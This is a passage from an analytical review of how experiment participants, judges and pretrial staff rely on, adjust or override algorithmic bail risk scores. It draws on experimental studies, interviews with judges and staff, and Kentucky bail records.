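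Participants seemed to learn more from the model's estimates than from outcomes. Those who had to make an unaided estimate before seeing the score averaged 0.772 on those estimates, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw the score. They had apparently picked up a sense of scale from the scores for earlier defendants. This helps if the score is good, but people would presumably learn the wrong scale from a miscalibrated one, just as Vicente and Matute's participants kept an AI's bias after they had lost its help.

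### What confidence was worth

At the end of the experiment, Green and Chen asked participants how confident they were in their decisions and how accurate they thought the algorithm was. In every pretrial condition, more confident participants predicted no better than less confident ones, and participants did not rate the algorithm higher when it had been more accurate on the cases they saw. In three conditions, including the one that told participants the outcomes, they gave the score less weight in cases where its prediction was closer to the actual outcome.

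Green and Chen's earlier experiment with 554 participants, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), found that more confident participants predicted less well. One possible reason is that confident people give more extreme answers, which the scoring formula penalizes heavily when they are wrong. Participants were better at judging how much the risk score had influenced them, since their reports generally matched the measured influence.

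Participants' failure to track the algorithm's accuracy is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems. They all saw the same model, and its accuracy varied between them mostly because they drew different defendants. In the earlier experiment, its average accuracy score on a participant's 25 defendants ranged from 0.69 to 0.91, about the range that chance alone would produce. Only participants in the one feedback condition learned any outcomes, so the others couldn't have known how accurate the model was. Those who saw outcomes also failed to track its accuracy, but 40 cases gave them little evidence to judge it by.

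There is better evidence that overconfidence leads people to neglect good advice. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) reports three experiments in which participants used five facts to predict whether a prospective juror favored physician-assisted suicide. They could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they rarely did. They were less accurate than the equation and highly overconfident. Overconfidence might protect a judge from a worthless score, but only by leading the judge to ignore good scores as well.

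People also used the scores differently for Black and white defendants. In Green and Chen's earlier experiment, when the score was higher than people's average unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also went above the score in 30.0% of cases with Black defendants and 22.0% of cases with white defendants. Race itself didn't significantly predict these departures once the researchers accounted for criminal record and other facts, so participants seem to have counted again the prior arrests and convictions that the model had already included. Showing people outcomes didn't correct this. In the later experiment, participants who saw outcomes had the widest gap of any group, averaging 1.3 percentage points above the score for Black defendants and 2.8 below it for white defendants.

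### When feedback helped

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested outcome feedback on people who had no score to rely on. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 participants across four sets of cases, and randomly chose who would learn the outcome after each prediction. In the two sets from Broward County, the share of correct predictions was:

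| Outcome to predict | How common it was | Without feedback | With feedback | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% |
| Violent rearrest | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% |

The figures with feedback come from the last 10 of each participant's 50 predictions, after they had time to learn. Feedback made a large difference only where the outcome was rare. Participants had read repeatedly that about one in nine defendants was rearrested for violence, but without feedback they still predicted it far too often. Those who saw outcomes learned to answer "no" more often.

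This doesn't show that participants became better at picking out the dangerous defendants, because answering "no" for everyone would have been right 89% of the time. Lin and colleagues didn't compare how well people ranked defendants with and without feedback, because participants' sense of the scale changed as they learned. According to Scientific American, researchers whose earlier study had found people and COMPAS about equally accurate contested Lin and colleagues' main finding that algorithms usually beat people.

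These results are more consistent with the other two experiments than they first appear. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues drew their 50 cases from the same set as the first row of the table, and 48% of their defendants reoffended too. Participants had no large misconception about the overall rate that feedback could correct, and an experiment with 20 people could not detect a two-point improvement like the one Lin and colleagues found.

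The results conflict with Green and Chen's partly because the researchers measured success differently. Suppose a participant learns from feedback to answer 0%. If a defendant's risk is 11% and the participant would otherwise have said 60%, the chance of being on the correct side of 50% rises from 11% to 89%. If the risk is 30% and the participant would otherwise have said 30%, both answers count as "no", so the chance of being correct stays at 70%, but the average score under Green and Chen's formula drops from 0.79 to 0.70. The same reaction to feedback can therefore produce a large improvement in one experiment and a loss in the other.

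Lin and colleagues didn't test whether outcomes teach people how far to trust an adviser. A recent experiment did, though not with court cases. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI chatbot that had instructions to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth question, where students had been unsure of their answer, it always disagreed with them. The share who adopted its answer was:

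| Chatbot's record so far | Students who saw correct answers | Students who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no difference. The two columns come from separate experiments, but Jones and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a third, in which they randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. This time the chatbot argued against an answer that the student had gotten right and felt sure of. With feedback, a chatbot with a perfect record talked 67% of students out of their answer, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

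Some students in the third experiment saw a single line naming an answer instead of a conversation, which is closer to how a judge sees a risk score. Fewer followed it, but feedback still mattered. With feedback, 25% adopted the answer after a perfect record and 6% after a record of errors. The difference was three percentage points without feedback.

So people can learn from outcomes whether to trust an adviser, at least when its record is extreme. Four cases are enough to notice that an adviser is always wrong, but no real risk score is always wrong or always right. The chatbot that was right half the time is a better comparison, because with two possible answers it was no more accurate than a coin flip. After seeing it make two mistakes in four conversations, 80% of students still took its advice. Engel and Grgić-Hlača had a similarly modest result when they combined feedback with payment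 and used a realistic score, as described in the section on warnings.

### The outcomes a judge never sees

Participants who got feedback in these experiments learned the outcome of every case. Judges can learn outcomes only for the defendants they release, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) illustrates the problem with bail, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives loans, job applications and school admissions as other examples. Judges' information about released defendants is also incomplete. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that judges are most likely to hear about someone when a prosecutor brings that person back on a new charge.

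Suppose that a worthless score labels 100 defendants "high" and another 100 "low", and that 20% of each group would fail if released. A judge who trusts the score detains 90 of the "high" group and 10 of the "low" group. On average, the result is:

| Label | Released, failed | Released, succeeded | Detained, would have failed | Detained, would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 8 | 18 | 72 |
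| Low | 18 | 72 | 2 | 8 |

The judge jails 72 people labeled "high" who would have caused no trouble, and never sees evidence of the mistake. Of the ten people with that label whom the judge releases, two fail, and these failures seem to confirm that the label is informative. The eight successes are easy to explain away, because the judge presumably had some reason for releasing those ten people, such as a steady job, and can take credit for spotting it. Einhorn and Hogarth's *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981) notes that when people have a causal story to draw on, contradictory evidence can reinforce their beliefs.

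A judge who kept careful records could discover the problem by comparing 2 failures out of 10 defendants labeled "high" with 18 out of 90 labeled "low." Looking only at the "high" group can't show whether the label separates them from anyone else. If the score were useful and only 10% of the "low" group failed, the top row of the table would be the same, and only the bottom row would change, from 18 failures to 9.

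Ten releases are also too few to show much about these defendants' level of risk. Two failures in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. A judge who believed that "high" meant a 40% risk would need around 42 releases for a good chance of learning that the real figure was 20%. If the judge released one in ten defendants with that label, reaching 42 releases would take about 420 defendants.

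Some researchers doubt that selective feedback does much harm. In the experiments in *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007), people who learned from selective feedback performed no worse for it. They used their general knowledge of the task to fill in the outcomes they didn't see. The follow-up experiments in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* support the idea that people record an unseen outcome as whichever one they consider most likely.

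Filling in unseen outcomes from general knowledge works well if that knowledge is sound. In the bail example, two judges see the same ten outcomes, including two failures, and the true failure rate is 20%. A judge who assumes that people labeled "high" usually fail would add 90 imagined failures and remember a rate of 92%, while one who assumes that most succeed would add 90 imagined successes and remember a rate of 2%. When nobody has validated the score, the judge's assumption about the label may come from the label itself.

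A single publicized failure can undermine this confidence, but it is usually weak evidence about the score. Of the 20 released defendants who fail in the table, 18 have the "low" label, because the judge releases far more of them. If one of the 20 commits a crime that makes the news, the odds are nine to one that the person was labeled low risk. With the useful score, they would still be nine to two. The first publicized failure is therefore likely to make the score look bad whether or not it works.

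Suppose the judge thinks the score is equally likely to be useful (10% of "low" defendants fail) or worthless (20% fail). A failure by a "low" defendant is twice as likely if the score is worthless, so one failure should raise the judge's estimate of the chance that it is worthless from 50% to 67%. Each success should multiply the odds that the score is worthless by 0.8 / 0.9, so about six successes cancel out one failure. A judge who reads about the failure but never hears about the successes will lose faith in a useful score almost as readily as in a worthless one.

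A failure by someone labeled "high" has the opposite effect. The judge overrode the score, which now appears to have been right, so the judge may release only 2 of the next 100 such defendants instead of 10. The judge would then lose most of the evidence that could have corrected the overreaction. There is little direct evidence on how publicized failures affect real judges, but Jones and colleagues found that trust in the chatbot started high and fell after visible errors, and some Detain/Release players rewrote their rules after one or two newspaper notices.

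Lin and colleagues suggest that courts ask judges to record their own risk estimates and then regularly send them reports showing, for example, how many of the people they considered high risk were rearrested. Judges would then see rates instead of single outcomes, which might avoid the all-or-nothing thinking that hurt Green and Chen's participants. Lin and colleagues expect that such reports would more easily correct a tendency to overestimate risk than improve judges' ability to tell which defendants are riskier. The reports would also leave out how detained people would have behaved if released, so a judge who detains nine out of ten people labeled "high" would get a report on only one of them.

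## How judges and pretrial staff adjust scores in court

Participants in an experiment see the score exactly as the researchers prepared it. In court, pretrial staff often handle the score before the judge sees it, and they sometimes change the facts that go into it or argue against its recommendation. Judges then follow the score in some cases, overrule it in others, and sometimes cite it to defend a decision they would have made anyway. Most of these adjustments have a plausible reason, but the people who make them rarely have the outcome data to tell whether the adjustments improve prediction.

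### Twenty-seven judges in four courts

Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. They worked in four large urban courts, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West, and made up 44% of the judges who handled pretrial hearings there. The interviews averaged 52 minutes. Esthappan also spoke to 46 pretrial officers, public defenders and prosecutors, and watched 50 hours of hearings in the Midwestern court.

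The four courts each used a different tool. All the tools counted age, charges and criminal record. Three also counted drug or alcohol use and education or employment, and one counted the defendant's attitudes. Esthappan doesn't report how well any tool predicted outcomes locally, so the interviews can show how judges adjusted the scores but not whether they trusted the scores too much or too little.

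Many judges thought the scores gave too much weight to old criminal records, which they saw as possible stand-ins for race and poverty. One had similar doubts about counting unemployment and not having finished school. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. The defendant had a high score because of a long record, and pretrial staff recommended maximum conditions or electronic monitoring. Garcia refused and said judges have to bring their life experience to these decisions.

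Garcia also thought the scores missed important facts, including juvenile records, victims and weapons, and was especially worried about guns with extended magazines. Several months after the interview, Esthappan watched Garcia follow a standard script to decide six cases in half an hour. In the seventh, the defendant had allegedly used an extended magazine, and the defense lawyer cited a low score to argue for release. Garcia interrupted to order detention and said the charge outweighed the score.

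Time pressure affected how closely judges looked at a score. Hearings lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most often about five. A judge called Brown said a high score normally prompted him to look for the reason behind it. When he was in a hurry, though, he went straight to the number and used it to guess whether the prosecutor would ask for detention, which gave him less chance to catch a mistake in the score.

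Another judge, Williams, doubted the interview answers that went into her county's scores but still found very high and very low scores useful. Judges in the Southern court were more skeptical than the others and were largely unfamiliar with the officers who prepared the scores. A judge who knows the officers may have reason to trust that they entered the facts correctly, but this familiarity is not evidence that the formula has any predictive value.

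### Believing a score or using it as cover

Some judges valued the scores for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A judge called Hall admitted sometimes citing a score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Others dreaded reading in the news that someone they had released had hurt somebody. In most of the hearings Esthappan watched, the judge began by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. Judges then cited the score when it supported their decision. When it didn't, they said "despite the risk score" and gave a brief moral assessment of the case.

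A judge who believes a score changes their estimate of the defendant's risk because of it. If the judge has already decided and cites the score only to justify that decision, the score has no influence, no matter how often the judge mentions it. In an intermediate case, a judge already thinks a defendant is safe to release but would be afraid to do so without a document to cite. The score then changes the decision without changing the judge's estimate.

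Interviews can't reliably show whether a risk score changed a judge's decision. Testing this would require showing the judge the same defendant with a different score and seeing whether the decision changed. How often judges cite scores in court is therefore a poor measure of automation bias.

Esthappan concludes that judges used scores selectively to legitimate punitive decisions. The interviews support selective use more clearly than punitive use. Hall's example, the clearest case of using a score to shield a decision from criticism, involved leniency toward someone a victim wanted in jail. Garcia's order to detain the defendant with the extended magazine went against the score. The stronger argument for Esthappan's view is that judges risk criticism when they release someone with a high score who then commits a crime, but face no political consequences for jailing someone with a low score.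 Since release is safer for the judge when the score is low, the overall effect of scores on detention should depend partly on how many defendants get high scores.

### Changes the judge may never see

*Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) studied the staff who prepare the scores. The research included 74 people who work in or around the pretrial system, 48 of them in Virginia, and visits to eight jurisdictions. All of Virginia's pretrial agencies use the interview-based VPRAI, with a table called the Praxis that converts the risk level and type of charge into a recommendation for release or detention.

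Staff could affect what reached the judge in several ways:

| What staff affect | Example | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a score | Jail staff report that a defendant declined the interview | No score, and perhaps a note about lack of cooperation |
| The inputs | An officer changes the answer on employment or drug history | What looks like an ordinary score |
| The recommendation | An officer formally overrides it | The officer's recommendation and written reasons |
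| The rest of the report | An officer writes about aggravating or mitigating facts | The tool's recommendation alongside the officer's argument |

Changes to the inputs are the most troubling because nobody in the courtroom can see them. One officer said that when a defendant is close to the line between a recommendation for release and one against it, "I will go back and play with it." The officer changed the answers about employment and drug history to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes kept the new answers if they seemed legitimate. A judge who relies on such a score is partly following the officer's opinion, but would reasonably think the score came from the tool alone.

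Other differences were unintentional. Two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether "employed" means working 20 or 30 hours a week, so a defendant who works 25 hours could get a different score depending on who conducts the interview. The manual lists past drug treatment as a sign of drug abuse but doesn't define how far back "the past" goes.

Virginia's guidelines tell officers to override no more than 15% of recommendations. This limit covers only formal overrides, so an officer can stay under it by changing inputs or adding a persuasive note. One officer never used overrides, believing that the tool works best when staff apply it faithfully. Another used them so freely that the state asked about it.

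Some officers also overrode recommendations to avoid blame. One recommended against bond for people charged with child sex offenses because of "the optics of the charge", although such defendants often have no record. Another did the same for people charged with rape, fearing that they might rape someone else if released, and preferred to "let the judge override me". If a rushed judge assumes that the officer had evidence of risk, the defendant may stay in jail because the officer and the judge each relied on the other to decide.

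When pretrial staff change the inputs to a risk score, the score becomes harder to validate. A study that uses the recorded scores tests both the formula and the staff's habits. Its results may not apply to an office that changes inputs more often than the offices studied, even if the formula is the same.

Tools that don't use interviews leave less room for such changes but still allow some. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), from the group that helps courts adopt the PSA, tells courts to use the developers' definitions and ignore anything defendants report about themselves. But a rural manager told Riley that the state agency had let each county fill in the software fields however made the most sense to it. Kentucky has state-run call centers calculate its PSA scores, which makes the scoring easier to supervise. But officers there still write reports about defendants'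 finances, past conduct and drug use that can persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation.

### Why eight judges ignored an explanation

Showing judges what drives a score might help them adjust it sensibly. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) tried this with eight state judges who already used the PSA and had served 16 years on average. The judges read about invented defendants based on real Iowa cases, thought aloud, and chose release conditions after seeing the PSA's recommendation.

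They then saw a counterfactual explanation, a list of single changes to the defendant's record that would each have changed the recommendation. It might show that one fewer missed court date would have led to lighter supervision. The researchers hoped judges would use the list to see how sensitive the recommendation was to each fact, and then decide how much to rely on the recommendation.

At first, none of the judges used the explanations as intended. The explanations listed hypothetical changes to the defendant's record, but the judges thought the record had really changed, and some asked which of the changes they should apply. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored them. The researchers gave the last four judges a live presentation on how to use the explanations. Nearly all of them could then describe the explanations correctly, but they still didn't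 change their decisions.

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is partly responsible. Lawyers learn to ask what would have happened if a person had acted differently, but not what score a formula would have given someone with a different past. The layout may also have been confusing, and the study was small.

The judges' reaction was also more reasonable than it may seem. A useful tool should give a lighter recommendation when a missed court date is removed, so an explanation that shows this change doesn't show whether the tool is accurate. It can show that a defendant is close to a cutoff, or that one doubtful fact strongly affects the recommendation. One judge saw this use and said that a large jump caused by a single fact would raise questions about the underlying math. Such a fact might also prompt the same judge to ask for more information at a hearing.

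The judges' comments about the PSA were mixed. One claimed never to look at the recommendations in court and called the tool "totally not valid" for domestic violence. Another looked closely at the individual facts when the recommendation was in the middle of the range but was happy to accept it at either end. A third reported being asked at a training to defer to the PSA so that researchers could evaluate it. One of the researchers had attended that training, where judges were in fact told that they kept full discretion but that the tool could not be evaluated if they never followed it. A judge who takes this as an instruction to defer may follow a score without trusting it.

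Another judge objected that a defendant aged 20 or under with no record had a score of 2 for new criminal activity, not 1. The judge seems to have thought that "new criminal activity" meant the current charge, but the extra point on the scale came from the defendant's age. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* includes data that can be used to check whether that point was justified. Released defendants in the county with the lowest failure-to-appear score had no pending charges, convictions or missed court dates, so they could score 2 for new criminal activity only by being 22 or younger. Of these 1,515 younger defendants, 10.9% had new criminal activity, compared with 8.3% of the 2,661 older ones. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance, so lowering the score to 1 would have made the prediction slightly worse.

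### First impressions and the intuitive override

*The Intuitive-Override Model*, by DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, describes how a judge might combine a risk score with a first impression. The model comes from the legal scholars Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, who drew on psychological research distinguishing fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. In this model, judges start with a quick intuition and should then use deliberation to check it. A risk score that conflicts with the intuition could prompt the judge to pause and deliberate.

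DeMichele and colleagues used the model to interpret interviews with judges in three cities that had adopted the PSA early, but they did not test it. The score was supposed to check judges' intuition, but what the judges described was often closer to using their intuition to check the score. Even the tool's strongest supporters mostly saw it as confirming decisions they had already reached, and as more useful for less experienced colleagues. They considered overriding it for reasons such as a weapons charge, mental illness or a frightened victim.

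If judges question a score only when it conflicts with their first impression, they will miss errors that affect both, such as a mistake in the criminal record.

One judge guessed that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool about 60%, and the two together about 80%. The guess illustrates how much some judges expect from their overrides. If the judge and the tool make independent errors, both are wrong in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of cases, and at least one is right in the other 80%. To reach 80% accuracy, the judge would have to choose the right answer every time the two disagreed. A judge who couldn't tell which was right, like the participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' bail experiment, would be right at most 60% of the time.

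According to Esthappan, an earlier national survey by DeMichele and others found that 63% of judges always or often agreed with the scores, while 79% always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% usually made decisions consistent with the recommendations without usually agreeing with the scores. Some may have reached the same decision for their own reasons, and others may have wanted consistency or protection from blame.

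Some of the judges DeMichele and colleagues interviewed wanted better evidence. One asked for validation with local data, and another wanted to know what percentage of people with a given score come to court.

### When an adjustment could improve prediction

An adjustment improves a prediction only if it adds information the score doesn't already contain and is about the right size. The adjustments that judges and staff described fall into four types, some much more likely than others to meet both conditions.

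The most promising adjustment is to add a fact that the tool lacks. The PSA leaves out juvenile records and everything defendants say about themselves, so a judge who learns that someone has just completed drug treatment has information that the score doesn't reflect. The tool also gives a 23-year-old and a 62-year-old the same points for age. People tend to commit less crime as they get older, so discounting an old record in a case like the one Garcia described could well make a PSA score more accurate.

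A tool may leave out a fact because it doesn't help predict anything, and a judge who knows that a fact matters may not know how much. Counties also use different tools, so the same fact can be new information in one county and not in another. The VPRAI already includes unemployment, for example, but the PSA does not.

Adjusting a score to correct for bias can help if the judge is right about the bias. One judge told DeMichele and colleagues that a Black defendant's drug convictions might reflect heavier policing, since Black and white people use drugs at similar rates. Discounting those convictions could improve a prediction of what the defendant will do but worsen a prediction of rearrest. Most validation studies measure only arrests or charges, so they don't show whether the discount makes predictions of behavior more accurate. A judge who discounts a factor such as unemployment is guessing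 unless a local validation study has tested whether it predicts missed court dates.

Applying a moral view of the charge is the least likely to improve prediction. A shocking charge concerns what a defendant may have done already, and it can be a poor guide to what comes next. In Bernalillo County, a violent current charge had a correlation of only 0.058 with new violent crime. The PSA's violence flag already counts such a charge, so a judge who sees the flag and then adds more for the charge may be counting it twice. Among defendants there who faced first- or second-degree felony charges and picked up a new charge while released, the new charge was less serious in 93% of cases. (This is partly because few charges are more serious.)

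A judge might still reasonably be more cautious about a small risk of murder than a larger risk of shoplifting. This is a judgment about how much risk to accept, not a correction to the score, and it is easier to debate if the judge presents it that way. Similarly, an officer told Riley that a homeless daily heroin user might die if released. The concern is understandable, but the score isn't designed to predict overdoses, so the officer was pursuing a different goal rather than correcting the score.

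It is easy to count a fact again when the score already includes it, and doing so usually makes the prediction worse. *Pretrial Assessment Tools* notes that the tools rely mostly on facts that judges often consider already. APPR's *How the PSA Works* says to weigh the scores "along with other information", but in practice much of that information is the same criminal record. One judge in the study by Yacoby and colleagues focused mainly on pending charges, missed court dates and violent offenses, and only then on the scores built from them. The online participants in Green and Chen's experiments seemed to count prior arrests and convictions twice, and some of the students who played Detain/Release made up corrections with even less basis.

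### Counting a missed court date twice

Suppose a 30-year-old defendant missed one court date eight months ago and has no convictions, pending charges or other missed dates. Under the point tables in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), one missed date in the past two years adds two points, which gives a failure-to-appear score of 3. The judge sees the 3, then notices the missed date on the same page and treats it as a further reason for concern, although the score already counts it. If the judge gives it the same weight as the tool did, the total rises to four points, which is effectively a score of 4.

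The Bernalillo County data show what this does to the judge's estimate:

| How the judge treats the missed date | Points | Score | Released defendants with this score who missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 1 | 10.8% |
| Counts it once | 2 | 3 | 23.7% |
| Counts it twice | 4 | 4 | 30.4% |

Counting the missed court date twice raises the estimate by nearly seven percentage points, though the judge has learned nothing new. The judge is in effect treating one missed date as two, and the PSA gives four points to someone who has missed two or more dates in the past two years.

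The true error is probably larger. This defendant would also score 2 for new criminal activity, and only 16.8% of people in the county with that pair of scores missed court. Among people who scored 4 for failure to appear and 2 for new criminal activity, 28.9% missed court. By that comparison, double counting overstates the risk by about 12 percentage points. These figures are approximate because they cover only released defendants and because people with the same scores can have different records.

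Missed court dates are a particularly bad fact to count twice because they already account for much of the failure-to-appear score's predictive power. In Bernalillo County, the number of dates missed in the past two years correlated at 0.223 with missing court again, compared with 0.251 for the whole score.

A judge who starts with the score and raises it for a fact that the score already includes counts that fact twice. Looking at the record does not itself cause this error. If a judge estimated a 24% risk from the record alone and averaged that with the 24% that the score implies, the result would still be 24%.

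The details of a missed court date can give a judge information that the score leaves out. The PSA treats a date missed last week the same as one missed 23 months ago, and two missed dates the same as seven. It also doesn't count missed probation hearings. A judge has reason to go below the score if the defendant was in the hospital that day, or above it if the defendant fled the state. In both cases, the judge should adjust only for the detail, because the score already includes the missed date.

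## Bail records from Kentucky and a mid-Atlantic city

Both sets of bail records come from places that used locally validated risk tools. In Kentucky, after a 2011 law recommended release without money bail for lower-risk defendants, judges became much more lenient toward them even though the scores hadn't changed. In a large mid-Atlantic city, about 90% of judges did worse at choosing whom to release than the tool they were overriding.

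### What changed in Kentucky in June 2011

Kentucky judges usually set bail by phone. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer calls the judge and describes the defendant and the alleged offense, and the judge decides in a few minutes, according to Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025). The defendant isn't on the call, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charges yet.

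In 2011 the officers used the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a list of 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. A score of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges heard only the risk level, not the score. A defendant with another case pending (7 points), a prior misdemeanor conviction (2), a missed court date (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) would score 13 and be labeled moderate. A prior felony conviction would add one point and change the label to high.

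Kentucky's pretrial agency had built the tool by fitting a regression to the state's court records. The JFA Institute, a research organization, produced a validation study in 2010, and the agency began using revised weights in March 2011. Local evidence therefore supported the tool's predictions.

House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011, required officers to tell the judge the defendant's risk level during the phone call. Doing so had been optional. The bill also added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

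The recommendation was far more lenient than existing practice. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that a cutoff matching their practice would have covered scores below 4, rather than below 14. Choosing the cutoff was a policy decision that validating the score couldn't settle.

### More release without bail, for a while

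Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the reform using records of more than a million criminal cases. In the months after the law took effect, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). The increase was larger for defendants with low or moderate scores. By early 2016, the overall increase had shrunk by more than half, to less than 6.5 points. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

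Many judges had never followed the recommendation. In Albright's data, judges granted release without money bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases before the law, and that share rose by 15 to 20 points afterward. Even when the recommendation's effect was strongest, judges still overrode it in about half of the cases it covered.

The law changed the terms of release more than it changed who was released. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that the overall release rate rose only slightly. The increase was probably small because money bail doesn't always keep people in jail. A defendant who would have paid $500 and gone home now goes home without paying, which matters to the defendant but doesn't affect the release rate.

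Missed court dates and pretrial crime both increased. Some increase is expected when more people are free, but supporters of risk assessment had hoped for a better tradeoff between release and misconduct. Albright cites an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and others that using an algorithm to make bail decisions could cut jail populations by 42% with no increase in crime. Kentucky instead released slightly more people and saw more misconduct, a result judges could have produced without any tool by being a little more lenient. Stevenson also found that the reform had no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for differing regional trends.

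It isn't clear why the effect faded. Kentucky replaced its own tool with the PSA in July 2013, so judges in 2016 were receiving a different score from the one used when the reform began. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2020) tested how well the PSA predicted outcomes in Kentucky, but published their results almost seven years after the state adopted it. Some judges may also have become more cautious after seeing released defendants miss court or get rearrested. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, conclude that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

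### The same prediction with a new recommendation

Most reforms introduce a score and a recommendation together, so researchers can't tell which of them changed decisions. Kentucky already had the score when a new law added the recommendation, which let Albright isolate the recommendation's effect. Albright used about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the tool's formula did not change. The analysis leaves out offenses for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because that change would have altered the mix of defendants.

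One method compares low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got a new recommendation in June 2011, with high-risk defendants, who didn't. It estimates the law's effect as the change in the first group minus the change in the second, which removes anything that affected both groups equally. By this estimate, the law raised the rate of release without money bail by 15 or 16 percentage points, about half of the 31% baseline.

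The other method looks at defendants close to a cutoff. Those with 13 points and those with 14 pose nearly the same risk, but after June 2011 only the first group got the recommendation. They differed in other ways too. The judge heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and more of the people with 14 points had felony convictions. These differences existed before the law as well, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap from the later one. The cutoff between low and moderate provides a check, because the label changes there but the recommendation doesn't:

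| Cutoff | Gap in release without money bail, before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low / moderate | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate / high | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

The 6.2 points could include more than the recommendation, since the law also required officers to mention the risk level. The top row suggests how often they had done so before. If the label has the same effect whenever the judge hears it, then judges were already using it in 7.9 / 9.9 = 80% of cases. The effect of the recommendation in percentage points is then:

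R = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". Before the law, the label accounted for at most the whole 6.5-percentage-point gap, so L can't be more than 6.5 / 0.8 = 8.1. That puts R between 4.6 and 6.2. Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 were released without money bail, so the recommendation raised the chance of such release for someone just below the cutoff by 30% to 40%.

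This range is less certain than it looks because it treats the 80% as exact, although that figure comes from less than three months of data before the law. The bottom of the range would fall to zero if judges had been using the label in only about half of cases.

Albright also ran a simpler test that doesn't depend on the 80% figure, looking at people charged with misdemeanors who had no points, meaning no pending cases, convictions or missed court dates. A judge hardly needs a tool to see that such a person is low-risk, so the label added almost no information. Yet release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in this group too, from 66%. This is strong evidence that something other than a better prediction changed the decisions.

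### Protection from blame

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from the blame they face when someone they release commits a crime. In Albright's model, the judge weighs that blame against the cost of jailing someone, and sets money bail when:

p × B > d × J

Here p is the chance of misconduct if the judge releases the defendant without bail, B is the blame the judge would face for that misconduct, d is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and J is the burden on the judge of jailing someone.

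Suppose that d is 50%, J is 1 and B is 5. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose risk is above 10%. If the legislature recommends release, the judge can say that the decision followed state policy, which might reduce B to 3 and so raise the threshold to about 17%. A defendant with a 14% risk now goes home without paying, although the judge's estimate of the risk is the same.

The model correctly predicts that decisions about high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation, would stay about the same. Albright also cites anecdotes consistent with the model. New York judges have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to, and a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal over a low bail that was inconsistent with the defendant's risk assessment. Some of the judges Esthappan interviewed also used scores to deflect blame.

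But this is not direct evidence about Kentucky judges' motives. They may have been obeying a new law, or have taken it as a sign of what the public wanted. McLaughlin and Spiess, in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, propose a more general model in which a recommendation becomes the default and decision-makers may have any of several reasons to avoid departing from it. Fear of blame also doesn't easily explain the fading, since legal protection should last as long as the law does. Perhaps judges gradually found that they could justify an override just by saying "flight risk" and that nobody held their overrides against them.

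None of these explanations requires judges to have trusted the score more. Protection from blame doesn't depend on the score's accuracy, so the same law would probably have changed decisions even if the score were worthless.

### Comparing judges with a tool at the same release rate

Kentucky's override rate doesn't show whether judges were wrong to override. A judge can accept the tool's risk ranking and still require bail from half of the defendants labeled "moderate", because the judge thinks the legislature is too lenient about how many people to release. A judge can also override because the tool's score seems wrong for a particular defendant, and only this kind of override tests the judge's skill at prediction.

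Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separated the two by comparing each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, the comparison is with a rule that releases the 85% with the lowest risk scores. The measure is:

Δ = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

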